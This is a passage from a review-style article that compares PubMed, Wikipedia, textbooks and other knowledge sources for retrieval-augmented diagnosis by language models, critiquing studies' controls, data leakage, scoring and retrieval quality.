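| Top-3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | +0.8 points |
| Top-5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −0.8 points |
| Average rank | 8 | 6 | 1 | −0.01 places |
| **RareBench only** | | | | |
| Top-1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.4 points |
| Top-3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +2.2 points |
| Top-5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2.4 points |
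| Average rank | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 places |

PubMed and Wikipedia perform about equally well overall. On RareBench, the better source depends on the metric. PubMed leads in top-3 accuracy for all five models and in average rank for four of them, while Wikipedia leads in top-1 and top-5 accuracy. It's hard to think of a medical reason why PubMed abstracts would be better than Wikipedia at getting a disease into the top three but worse at getting it into the top five.

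PubMed led in top-3 accuracy for all five models, but this could be chance. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, and the five results aren't independent, because all the models diagnosed the same hundred patients. Top-3 accuracy is also one of several scores on which PubMed could have come out ahead.

The main results table contains only GPT-4o's scores. On RareBench, PubMed has a slightly better average rank than Wikipedia (3.92 against 4.00, a total difference of eight places over a hundred patients), but Wikipedia's top-5 accuracy is 2 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't support a preference for either source, at least for PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia summaries that a model finds in this way. Rose and colleagues used only PubMed from then on, so there are no Wikipedia results for patients with incomplete histories.

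### When the history is incomplete

A full patient profile makes diagnosis easier than it is in a clinic, where the doctor has to ask for the information. In their second set of tests, Rose and colleagues had one model play the patient, with the full profile in its prompt, and another play the doctor. The patient model confirms or denies what the profile mentions and otherwise answers "I don't know". The doctor model starts with some basic details, such as age, sex and main complaint, for DDXPlus and iCraft-MD, but with no information for RareBench.

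The table for these tests has rows for retrieval alone, but no baseline without it. A separate appendix table supplies one, since it reports how the same models did after five questions with no search. Top-1 accuracy comes first in each cell, followed by the average rank in brackets:

| | | DDXPlus | iCraft-MD | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No search | 45% (4.13) | 40% (5.58) | 11% (7.84) |
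| | PubMed | 52% (3.32) | 49% (5.36) | 40% (5.27) |
| Llama3.1-70B | No search | 45% (4.15) | 29% (6.48) | 30% (6.04) |
| | PubMed | 39% (5.03) | 34% (6.86) | 29% (5.86) |
| Llama3.1-8B | No search | 23% (6.85) | 10% (8.78) | 5% (8.38) |
| | PubMed | 21% (7.42) | 9% (9.48) | 4% (9.69) |

GPT-4o improved on all three collections. Its gain on RareBench was 29 points, far larger than sampling error for a hundred patients. The two Llama models' scores barely changed on RareBench, and the smaller model did slightly worse on all three collections.

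The 29-point gain is hard to credit to PubMed, however, because the two runs used separately simulated conversations. The doctor in RareBench starts with no information and has five questions to discover findings such as a tremor, a damaged liver and a brownish ring in the eye. A run that asks better questions will produce better diagnoses with or without a search. GPT-4o's 11% also looks too low. Llama3.1-70B got 30% and UltraMedical-70B got 40% under the same conditions, although GPT-4o is at least as good as either of them in top-1 accuracy when it has the full patient profile. Even with 15 questions and no search, GPT-4o reached only 36%, but it reached 50% with five questions when it had similar solved cases in place of search results. The most likely explanation is that the conversations in the baseline run went badly. The coordinating model in the full system can also set goals for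 the doctor's questions. If it did so only in the search run, that run had an advantage unrelated to PubMed.

A second comparison in the same paper favors retrieval more. Rose and colleagues tested the diagnosis-writing component without a search and then the full system, which adds the search, again after five questions. This component uses similar solved cases for DDXPlus and RareBench, and step-by-step reasoning for iCraft-MD. Adding the search raised top-1 accuracy for all three models on all three collections, by 1 to 16 points (7.6 on average). The average rank improved in eight of the nine cases. This is the paper's best evidence for searching, and it fits the idea that medical text is more useful to a model that is less certain of the diagnosis. But the two runs probably used separate conversations too, and the coordinating model's instructions for the diagnosis may have differed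 between them, so some of the gain could come from elsewhere in the system.

In this test the search comes after the questions, so it can't help the doctor decide what to ask. With more rounds, it could inform the questions from the second round on. GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy on DDXPlus rose from 74% after one round to 78% after two and 86% after three, but the patient also answered up to five more questions in each round.

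GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on those answers. With a PubMed search in every case, it got 7% of the RareBench patients right with no questions, 40% after five, and 45% with the full profile. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with simulated patients based on exam questions. When they cut the number of exchanges from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%.

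The doctor model could also consult textbooks or the web. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, got worse with every aid, most of all with textbooks. GPT-4 did best with web search, at 43.9%, but it scored 51.6% in the paper's main comparison of models, so it isn't clear that the web helped.

### A search that starts from the findings

*DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of searching with an incomplete history, and it uses better controls. It gave five models short videos of 71 neurological patients from published case reports. Each model described visible signs, such as a tremor or a drooping eyelid, and listed possible causes. It then asked questions, ordered tests and made a diagnosis.

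In the retrieval version, a second model translates the description into standard medical terms and uses those to search Europe PMC, a literature database that overlaps heavily with PubMed. It extracts possible causes from the titles and abstracts and adds them to the first model's list. Because the search starts from a finding, it doesn't depend on the first model having listed the right disease.

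Adding diseases found through the search to the models' own lists raised the share of patients whose list contained the true cause from 7–10% to 62–65%. Accuracy improved much less. With the original case reports removed from the results, so that no model could find the patient it was diagnosing, the search significantly raised accuracy for two of the five models, MiMo-v2.5 and MiniMax-M3.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the content of the search results was responsible. In one control, they gave each model only its own list of causes before it questioned the patient. This lowered accuracy for three models, perhaps because a written list narrows what a model asks about. In another control, they added causes that the search had found for a patient with a different kind of symptom, cut to the same length. Accuracy went back up, even though these causes were irrelevant to the patient.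 Only MiMo-v2.5 gained more from the relevant search results than from the irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate of the five models, gained from neither.

So a longer list of possibilities can improve the diagnosis whatever is on it, apparently by prompting the model to order more suitable tests. Rose and colleagues had no control of this kind, so when their models did better with a search, the PubMed text itself may have helped, or any text that named a few more diseases may have had the same effect.

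Test results improved accuracy much more than retrieval did. When Li and colleagues gave the models the results that had settled each diagnosis, accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points.

### A perfect score on DDXPlus

Balasubramanian and Dakshit (2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on 10,000 DDXPlus patients in *Can Public LLMs be used for Self-Diagnosis of Medical Conditions?* They reported that accuracy rose with retrieval from 63.07% to 100% for GPT-4 and from 6.01% to 100% for Gemini, although the figure with retrieval is 98% in the paper's introduction. In contrast, GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy on DDXPlus was 69% with PubMed, with Wikipedia and with no search.

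The difference is in what the models searched. Balasubramanian and Dakshit built their knowledge source from DDXPlus, using the same symptoms, medical histories and personal details as in the test prompts. Searching these simulated records for a patient's findings will tend to return records that the same program generated for the same disease. It could even return the patient's own record, because the paper doesn't mention removing the 10,000 test patients from the source.

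A model can get the answers from its prompt without having learned them in training, so Balasubramanian and Dakshit can't rule out data leakage by arguing that they didn't train a model. Their result shows that GPT-4 and Gemini can match an artificial patient to records from the same generator, which is much easier than diagnosing a patient with the help of medical literature. When Rose and colleagues showed GPT-4o similar solved cases from DDXPlus, its top-1 accuracy also jumped, to 96%.

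The scoring widened the gap further. The models had no list of possible diseases to choose from, and an answer counted as correct if any disease in it matched the true one, however many it named. The matching compared text, with a dictionary for abbreviations such as URTI (upper respiratory tract infection). For one patient with a URTI, GPT-4 wrote "Upper respiratory infection", which a strict comparison would reject because "tract" is missing. With the DDXPlus records in the prompt, the model can copy the exact name, so part of GPT-4's 37-point gain may come from matching the expected wording rather than from better diagnosis.

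Gemini's 6% is also a poor measure of its medical knowledge, and a baseline that low leaves room for a large improvement. The model ignored the formatting instructions in about a fifth of cases. For an 18-year-old man with a URTI, it answered with asthma, diabetes, hypertension, malaria, typhoid, epilepsy, meningitis, pneumonia, stroke and HIV/AIDS, which is closer to a list of well-known diseases than to a differential diagnosis.

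Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* as a case of retrieval improving accuracy on DDXPlus, but they do not mention that the models were searching DDXPlus itself.

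## What the choice of knowledge source changes

GPT-4 and Gemini reached their perfect scores on DDXPlus by searching records from the same generator as the test patients. A milder version of this problem explains most of the large differences between knowledge sources in published experiments, where a source does far better than the others when the test questions come from it. When the questions are patient descriptions, which don't come from PubMed or Wikipedia, choosing one over the other usually changes accuracy by only a point or two.

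### What the sources contain

Besides PubMed and Wikipedia, researchers often use medical textbooks and StatPearls, an online reference for doctors. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, cut all four into passages, and the resulting collections differ enormously in size:

| Source | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 23.9 million abstracts | 23.9 million |
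| Wikipedia | 6.5 million articles | 29.9 million |
| StatPearls | 9,330 articles | 301,200 |
| Textbooks | 18 books | 125,800 |

PubMed has about 190 times as many passages as the textbooks, but many of them concern treatments, laboratory work or whole populations and contain little about what a disease looks like in one patient. Most Wikipedia passages have nothing to do with medicine.

Textbooks, like encyclopedias, describe diseases rather than single studies, and they often explain how a disease differs from similar ones. For example, one disease summary that a language model condensed from several sources states that patients with acute bronchitis have little or no fever, and that a high fever suggests pneumonia. This kind of detail can change the order of a differential diagnosis and is more likely to come from a textbook than from a drug trial report.

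Cutting long texts into passages can undo some of this advantage, because a paragraph about symptoms may not name the disease if the chapter heading already did. Xiong and colleagues therefore attached the headings to each StatPearls paragraph. Abstracts are short enough that they don't need to be split.

### The same questions with each source

Xiong and colleagues compared the sources on MIRAGE, their collection of 7,663 multiple-choice questions. Their software, MedRAG, can search any of the four sources alone or all four together. It retrieves passages with BM25, which matches words, or with Contriever, SPECTER or MedCPT, which match meaning. It can also merge the results of BM25 and MedCPT, or of all four retrievers. The search used the question without the answer choices, and the model received the 32 top-ranked passages.

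Three of the five question sets consist of exam questions. MedQA-US has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, most of which are based on a short patient history. MMLU-Med covers subjects such as anatomy and genetics, and MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams. The other two sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions about research findings.

The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. Each range runs from the worst to the best of the six retriever settings.

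| Source | MedQA-US | MMLU-Med | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 65.0 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 74.3 |
| PubMed | 63.7–66.7 | 71.7–75.6 | 53.1–55.5 | 54.8–69.0 | 75.7–88.5 |
| Wikipedia | 63.5–66.0 | 72.0–74.2 | 52.7–55.2 | 22.2–31.0 | 66.8–76.2 |
| StatPearls | 64.7–67.5 | 71.6–73.8 | 52.8–54.9 | 23.2–30.6 | 57.8–61.2 |
| Textbooks | 65.9–67.4 | 72.8–76.7 | 53.3–55.6 | 25.6–31.0 | 55.5–61.3 |
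| All four | 64.1–67.4 | 73.7–75.5 | 54.4–58.0 | 55.8–67.8 | 73.1–90.3 |

No source changed exam accuracy by more than four percentage points, and PubMed and Wikipedia were nearly tied. Averaged over the six settings, GPT-3.5 answered 64.8% of the MedQA questions correctly with PubMed and 64.6% with Wikipedia. Without a search, it answered 65.0% correctly.

Whether Wikipedia or PubMed gave better results on MedQA depended on the retriever. Wikipedia was about 2 points ahead with Contriever, whose training text included Wikipedia, while PubMed was 1.6 points ahead with MedCPT, which was trained on 255 million clicks by PubMed users. A researcher who tested only one of these retrievers could easily have credited the source with an advantage that came from how well the retriever suited it.

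Only the textbooks beat the baseline on MedQA in all six settings, by 1.5 points on average. Many American students use these books to prepare for this exam, so a close match between source and test may again explain the gain.

The experiment could have missed a difference of 1 or 2 percentage points between PubMed and Wikipedia. If switching sources changes the result for 15% of the questions, 1,273 questions give 80% power to detect a difference of about 3 points. PubMed also had an advantage in quantity, because its passages are nearly twice as long on average as Wikipedia's and the model received 32 from either source.

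Xiong and colleagues recommend PubMed because no other single source improves accuracy on all five question sets. On the exam questions, the improvement depends on picking the best of six retriever settings, and on MedMCQA even the best setting adds only a quarter of a point.

### Questions that come from PubMed

On PubMedQA, by contrast, retrieving from PubMed raised accuracy from 36% to as much as 69%, while retrieving from Wikipedia lowered it to 31% or less. PubMedQA consists of yes/no/maybe questions written from PubMed abstracts. For example, if the question is whether a drug reduces complications after an operation, the abstract of the study that tested the drug contains the answer.

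The original dataset supplies this abstract with the question. Xiong and colleagues removed it, so the retriever had to find it. Even when searching all four sources together, the retriever ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. Wikipedia and the textbooks seldom discuss the study that a question is about. PubMed also helped on BioASQ, whose questions come from the research literature too.

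When given passages from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 scored lower on PubMedQA than random guessing among the three answers would. This may be because it chose "maybe" when the passages didn't settle the question, and "maybe" is seldom correct in this dataset.

All of this is weak evidence about diagnosis. A PubMedQA question names the drug and the complication, and the same words appear in the abstract, whereas a patient's findings don't name the disease. Usually no abstract contains the answer for a particular patient, unless the patient has a published case report, like those in *DynamicDx*.

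The two research question sets also account for most of the average gain on MIRAGE. Searching all four sources with the merged retrievers raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 60.7% to 71.6%, and GPT-4's from 73.4% to 80.0%. These averages weight each question set equally, although PubMedQA has 500 questions and MedMCQA has 4,183. If every question counts equally instead, GPT-3.5's gain falls from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 points to 0.4.

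GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three exams. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8% on MedQA, from 89.4% to 87.2% on MMLU-Med and from 69.9% to 66.7% on MedMCQA. Only the drop on MedMCQA is clearly too large to be due to chance.

### A larger lead for PubMed

A more recent comparison favors PubMed on patient histories as well. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a collection from PubMed and Wikipedia. They tested GPT-3.5 with the collection's "medical" part (presumably PubMed), its "open-domain" part (presumably Wikipedia), both together, and the open web. The model received eight passages per question and revised its first answer before giving a final one.

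| Source | MedQA-US | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 61.5% | 36.7% |
| Medical | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Open-domain | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| Both | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Web | 66.3% | 60.2% |

On MedQA, retrieval from the medical part scored 3.4 points higher than retrieval from the open-domain part, and both scored above the baseline. The scores with retrieval are close to those in MIRAGE, but the baseline is 3.5 points lower than MIRAGE's, so much of the apparent benefit of retrieval comes from the lower baseline.

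The PubMedQA results are harder to reconcile. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 21 points here but lowered it by at least 5 in MIRAGE, even though the two studies had nearly the same baselines and nearly the same results with PubMed. A prompt that discouraged the answer "maybe" could explain a higher score with Wikipedia, but it should have raised the baseline too.

Another table in the same paper also has a problem. Of its 20 accuracies for two medical language models, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, 15 match MIRAGE's figures to within a tenth of a point. Four of the other five differ from MIRAGE's rounded figures in a single digit, such as 43.4 in place of 53.4. Li and Zhu used a different retriever, a different prompt, fewer passages and a smaller sample of MedMCQA, and they generated answers with some randomness, so a separate experiment would be very unlikely to agree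 this closely. The GPT-3.5 figures don't show the same pattern, but until someone explains the overlap, PubMed's 3.4-point lead is weak evidence.

### One source at a time for 53 diseases

*RAD* (2025) tests the sources on diagnosis itself, but it uses a classifier, which doesn't write a ranked list of diagnoses. The classifier learned from about 41,000 patients to decide which of 53 diseases a patient has, based on a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and laboratory results.

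The search also differs in that it returns the same results for every patient. The retriever looks up each disease by name and returns ten passages, which a language model condenses into one summary of the symptoms, test results and X-ray findings that point to the disease. The classifier learns to match patients with these summaries.

The developers trained the classifier with summaries from one source at a time. In the table, precision is the share of the classifier's diagnoses that were correct, and recall is the share of the patients' actual diseases that it found. Both are averages over the diseases. The last column is the mean of seven performance measures.

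| Source | Precision | Recall | All diseases right for a patient | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 39.1% | 47.1% | 41.7% | 56.2 |
| PubMed | 36.4% | 51.4% | 40.7% | 56.0 |
| Clinical guidelines | 39.2% | 50.3% | 41.4% | 56.7 |
| Medical books | 39.1% | 47.7% | 42.0% | 56.4 |
| All four | 39.1% | 54.7% | 42.3% | 57.3 |

PubMed has the lowest overall score of the single sources. *RAD* offers the explanation that research papers concentrate on new discoveries, experimental treatments and unusual cases, while the diagnostic criteria for well-known diseases are long settled. That is reasonable, and it fits the good result for guidelines, which set out such criteria. But PubMed is only 0.3 points behind Wikipedia, and the table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

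PubMed has the highest recall and the lowest precision of the single sources, so with it the classifier found more of the patients' diseases but also raised more false alarms. That could be preferable for a differential diagnosis.

It isn't clear how much the summaries help. The version without them scored 53.4 overall, but it also lacked the part of the network that combines the summaries with the patient's data, so some of the gain may come from that added part.

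### Medical Wikipedia and textbooks

One obvious improvement to Wikipedia as a source is to drop everything that isn't medical. Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024), in *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, used such a selection, MedWiki, and compared it with the textbooks on MedQA. They tested two small open models with 7 billion parameters each:

| Model | No retrieval | Medical Wikipedia | Textbooks |
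|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | 49.6% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
| LLaMA-2-chat | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.9% |

The textbooks scored 1.0 and 0.7 points higher than Wikipedia, which is 13 and 9 questions out of 1,273. Frisoni and colleagues considered the difference marginal and kept Wikipedia. In MIRAGE, the textbooks also beat Wikipedia on MedQA with every retriever setting.

The researchers considered PubMed but decided against it, partly because hosting it is expensive. They also argue that exam questions call for broad general knowledge, and that excerpts from specialized papers often don't apply to other situations and so add noise. As evidence, they cite a small model using medical Wikipedia that scored 58.3% on MedMCQA, while three others using PubMed scored between 39% and 43%. But these were different models with different training, so the knowledge source may have had little to do with the gap.

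Medical Wikipedia also had an advantage because its creators assembled its 293,593 articles by searching Wikipedia for every answer option in MedQA and MedMCQA. The collection therefore probably has an article on each option, though this doesn't reveal which one is correct. A diagnostic system given a list of 49 diseases could likewise look them all up in advance, but nobody could prepare a collection this way for an open question.

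Frisoni and colleagues got much larger gains without search by having PMC-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters, write five background passages for each question. With these passages, Zephyr-β's accuracy rose to 59.7% and LLaMA-2-chat's to 52.6%. Three of the five passages came from prompts that included the answer options, and PMC-LLaMA's training had included practice questions from the same exam. The passages therefore focused on exactly what the question asked, which Wikipedia excerpts seldom do. A newer model, LLaMA-3-Instruct, gained only 2.5 points from the passages.

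### The Bible as a knowledge source

*DynamicDx* showed that even irrelevant text can affect a model's accuracy. *Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by giving five open models passages from the Bible and from a file of random words. It tested the models on 858 multiple-choice questions about kidney disease.

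They also used two relevant sources: UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and nephSAP, the study program that the questions came from. In each case, the retriever returned the three chunks of about 1,000 words that best matched the question's wording. The table shows the average accuracy over four runs.

| Model | No retrieval | nephSAP | UpToDate | Bible | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
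| Mixtral 8x7b | 40.2% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7b | 36.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Zephyr-β | 29.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% | 32.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8b | 53.7% | 57.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% | 40.4% |
| Phi-3 | 51.4% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 42.4% |

Without the last two columns, Mixtral's results would look like a triumph for retrieval, with a gain of 14 points from UpToDate. The Bible did just as well. The control makes it possible to split the gain in two:

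$$A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{irrelevant}}) + (A_{\text{irrelevant}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Here *A* is accuracy. The first bracket is the benefit of relevant content, and the second is the effect of adding text of any kind. For Mixtral with UpToDate, 14.1 = −0.3 + 14.4, so the medical content contributed nothing measurable. For Llama 3, 1.7 = 3.7 − 2.0, so the content helped but the added text lowered accuracy. Comparing Llama 3 with UpToDate only to the baseline therefore understates the benefit of the content.

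The five models scored an average of 0.7 points higher with UpToDate than with the Bible, and 3.4 points higher with nephSAP. Only nephSAP, the source of the questions, led to higher scores than the Bible for every model.

The reason for Mixtral's large gain is unknown. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra text shifts the model's attention to other parts of the question, but their example uses a different, much smaller model. Another possible explanation is that a program extracted each answer by looking for certain phrases, so Mixtral could have scored better by phrasing its answers differently when the prompt contained passages, even if its answers were no more accurate. Its low baseline is consistent with this explanation.

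Many of the differences are statistically significant in the paper, but the test compares repeated runs on the same 858 questions. It doesn't account for variation from the choice of exam questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points. Gemma's 1.3-point gain with the Bible could easily disappear on another set of questions, but Mixtral's 14-point gain is much less likely to.

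The Bible is a crude control because it differs from medical text in style as well as content. A better control for an experiment with PubMed would be abstracts of the same length about unrelated diseases, similar to the irrelevant causes in *DynamicDx*. A direct comparison of PubMed with Wikipedia has less of this problem because both add text to the prompt, but the amount of text should still be the same.

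### PubMed or Wikipedia for ranking diagnoses?

Rose and colleagues compared PubMed and Wikipedia directly on ranked lists and found no consistent difference, even for rare diseases. The other experiments give little reason to expect one. The two sources tied on MIRAGE's patient histories. PubMed led in Li and Zhu's results, which have unexplained problems, and Wikipedia led by a fraction of a point in *RAD*. If either source is better for ordinary diagnosis, the advantage is probably small.

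The exam results are also an imprecise way to answer this question. A model that picks one of four answers gets no credit for moving the right disease from sixth place to third. General medical exams give little weight to very rare diseases, where PubMed's case reports should be most useful.

A diagnostic system can also search several sources at once instead of relying on one. In *RAD*, all four sources together scored 0.6 points higher than the best single one. In MIRAGE, the combined collection averaged 66.1% on MedQA, 1.3 points more than PubMed alone and 1.5 more than Wikipedia alone. At least some of that gain probably comes from the textbooks in the collection, which scored 66.5% on their own, slightly more than the full collection.

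## Why useful passages are missed or ignored

GPT-4o's accuracy on the DDXPlus patients was exactly the same with and without searching PubMed or Wikipedia. Either the search found nothing useful, or GPT-4o didn't use the useful passages it found. We can't tell from the score of the final list whether the search or the model's use of the passages needs improving.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had nine hospital residents or fellows and nine medical students or graduates check the passages, citations and answers for 200 questions.

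### How the experts checked each step

One hundred of the questions were sent by patients to doctors on an online consultation platform. Another hundred were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, with long descriptions of a patient. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. For retrieval, MedCPT selected 16 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls, textbooks and clinical guidelines.

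Kim and colleagues searched the five sources together and reported no results by source, so their experiment can't show whether PubMed or Wikipedia supplied better passages. Those two make up about 98% of the collection. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) warns that the largest sources in a merged collection can crowd out the others, and its system takes an equal number of passages from each source.

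Each question had a model answer, which the researchers broke down into almost ten essential statements on average. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly. In one training example for the annotators, the statement is that appendicitis can cause pain in the lower right abdomen of a young woman. A passage that lists ovarian cysts and ectopic pregnancy as causes of this pain is on the right topic but doesn't support the statement. This rule is a little too strict for differential diagnosis, because a passage about a competing disease can help rule that disease out.

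The experts compared every passage with every essential statement for its question, and every citation with every passage. These comparisons produced 80,502 annotations for 200 questions.

### One relevant passage in five

Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the exam cases did worse than the patients' questions:

| | Patients' questions | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% |
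| Questions whose top passage was irrelevant | 63% | 82% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% |
| Essential statements that the top 16 supported | 40% | 26% |

For exam cases, the passage that MedCPT ranked first was relevant 18% of the time, compared with 15% across all 16 passages. The ranking therefore did little to bring relevant passages to the top, and a system that used only the first few would miss most of them.

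The relevant passages were also spread unevenly across exam cases. If each passage had an independent 15% chance of being relevant, only about 7% of cases would have none among their 16. The actual figure was 37%, so the search worked fairly well for some cases but found nothing that even a perfect reader could have used for others.

### What the models cited

The models had to give references for their statements, and the experts traced these back to the passages. Two measures describe how well a model chose:

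$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant passages cited}}{\text{all retrieved passages cited}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant passages cited}}{\text{relevant passages retrieved}}$$

GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, a precision of 41%. Its recall was 49%, meaning it left about half of the relevant passages unused. Llama's precision was similar at 43%, but its recall was only 28%. Citing passages at random would give a precision of about 22%, so both models could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent.

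Llama also cited works that weren't among the passages. These made up 38% of its references, and the experts couldn't find 77% of them online. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%.

A model can use a fact from a passage without citing it, or cite a passage for a fact it would have produced anyway. The low recall therefore doesn't prove that the models failed to use half or more of the useful passages.

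### Answers with and without the search

With retrieval, the share of answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop is 12 answers out of 200. That would be significant in an exact McNemar test only if retrieval changed whether an answer was judged error-free in 30 cases or fewer. Some of these judgments would have changed on a second run anyway.

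The more informative result concerns the essential statements, which Kim and colleagues sorted by what the search had found. The table shows how much of the essential content the answers included, first without retrieval and then with it:

| Did the passages support the statement? | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the model cited the support | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Yes, but the model didn't cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
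| No | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The first two rows need some caution because a model that includes a fact is also more likely to cite a passage for it, which makes the first row look better and the second worse. The third row doesn't depend on what the model cited. When the passages lacked a fact, Llama was 6.5 points less likely to mention it than with no passages. Two-thirds of the essential statements fell into this group, so the losses there could easily outweigh the gains elsewhere.

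On the full set of exam questions that the hundred cases came from, retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%. GPT-4o's change is negligible, but neither model showed a benefit.

Some errors can be traced to the retrieved text. GPT-4o correctly judged 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal, but called it abnormal after reading a passage that put the upper limit at 25 in a different context. Both models understood a question about how long this year's flu lasts, but after reading about flu seasons, they gave the length of the season instead. For the question of whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. That text almost certainly came from Wikipedia, so searching only PubMed would have avoided this mistake.

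Clinicians in another experiment compared whole answers. Mingole and colleagues had collected 212 everyday health questions from students and staff at a US university. They gave the models a knowledge base made from a medical school's textbooks, guidelines and articles, and the retriever added the five closest passages to each question. Seven people, from third-year medical students to a board-certified physician, then chose the more clinically appropriate answer without knowing which one had used retrieval:

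| Model | Preferred the answer without retrieval | Preferred the answer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 4 |
| Llama3-8b | 6 | 0 |

The overall result, 176 to 35 against retrieval, comes mostly from Gemini. Without Gemini, the count is 40 to 31, well within chance. Irrelevant passages alone seem unlikely to explain such a lopsided result for Gemini, since GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the same knowledge base. The added text may have changed the length or style of Gemini's answers, or caused it to respond that the passages didn't contain the answer. Mingole and colleagues don't explain the result. They also measured preference rather than whether the diagnosis was right.

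### Search errors and reading errors

Kim and colleagues needed 18 people to find out where the benefit was lost. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, automate part of this work. Their software checks whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved passages, and a second language model rates how closely the answer sticks to those passages. Their case study used 59 questions about US guidelines for preventive care, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader and three passages per question:

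| | Answer stuck to the passages | Answer didn't stick to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer was in the passages** | 29 ("effective use") | 5 ("information blindness") |
| **Correct answer was not in the passages** | 20 ("lucky guess") | 5 ("correct rejection") |

The search failed for 25 questions, while the model did not use available information for only 5. This suggests the search is the larger problem here too, although the software looks for matching text and may miss an answer that a passage words differently.

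The label "lucky guess" is misleading because the sorting depends on how closely an answer follows the passages, not whether it is correct. Llama got 42 of the 59 questions right, but the left column contains 49, so at least 7 of those answers were wrong. The passages contained the needed information for only 34 questions, so at least 8 correct answers came without it. Llama presumably learned them in training, but anyone who looked only at the 71% accuracy would credit them to the search.

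Retrieval still helped a lot on these questions. Without it, Llama's accuracy was 35%. The questions were about details of particular guidelines, and the system searched those guidelines.

### Why a case description makes a poor query

One exam case in Kim and colleagues' supplement describes a one-year-old girl with frequent seizures. She sometimes stiffens and spreads her arms, and she has many pale patches on her skin and a thickened plaque on her lower back. These findings suggest tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease that causes benign tumors in the brain and other organs. The description also gives her vital signs, the week of pregnancy in which she was born, and the two epilepsy drugs she takes.

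A retriever such as MedCPT turns the whole case history into a single vector. The pale patches are the best clue, but the retriever has no instruction to give them more weight than the normal pulse, so the closest passages could easily be about epilepsy drugs in small children. MedCPT was also trained on searches that people typed into PubMed, which tend to be much shorter than a case history, and it can process only a limited amount of text.

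The description also lacks the name of the disease, which passages about tuberous sclerosis use repeatedly. *RAR2* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a baby who has weak arms and won't move the legs. The useful passages are about infant botulism, a form of poisoning by bacteria in the gut, but someone has to think of botulism first to find them.

Xu and colleagues therefore had the model reason about the question first, then used that reasoning as the search query. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a retriever that matches words. Accuracy was on average 4.8 points higher with the passages this found than with those found by searching with the question itself. On MedBullets, the source of Kim and colleagues' exam cases, Qwen scored 39.3% without retrieval, 39.3% with MedRAG, which searches with the question, and 47.4% when the search used its own reasoning.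 On MedQA the corresponding scores were 57.8%, 54.2% and 64.9%.

The keyword searches in Rose and colleagues' experiment were a shorter version of the same idea, since the model named the diseases to look up. A few disease names make a more focused query than a full case history, but they leave out the findings and the reasoning that connects them.

### Filtering the passages and rewriting the query

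Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a filter that reads the question and one passage at a time and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contains supporting evidence. Models not trained for this task did it badly, and GPT-4o discarded two-thirds of the relevant passages. Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' judgments. Of the passages this model kept, 59% were relevant, compared with 22% before filtering, but it still discarded about a third of the relevant ones.

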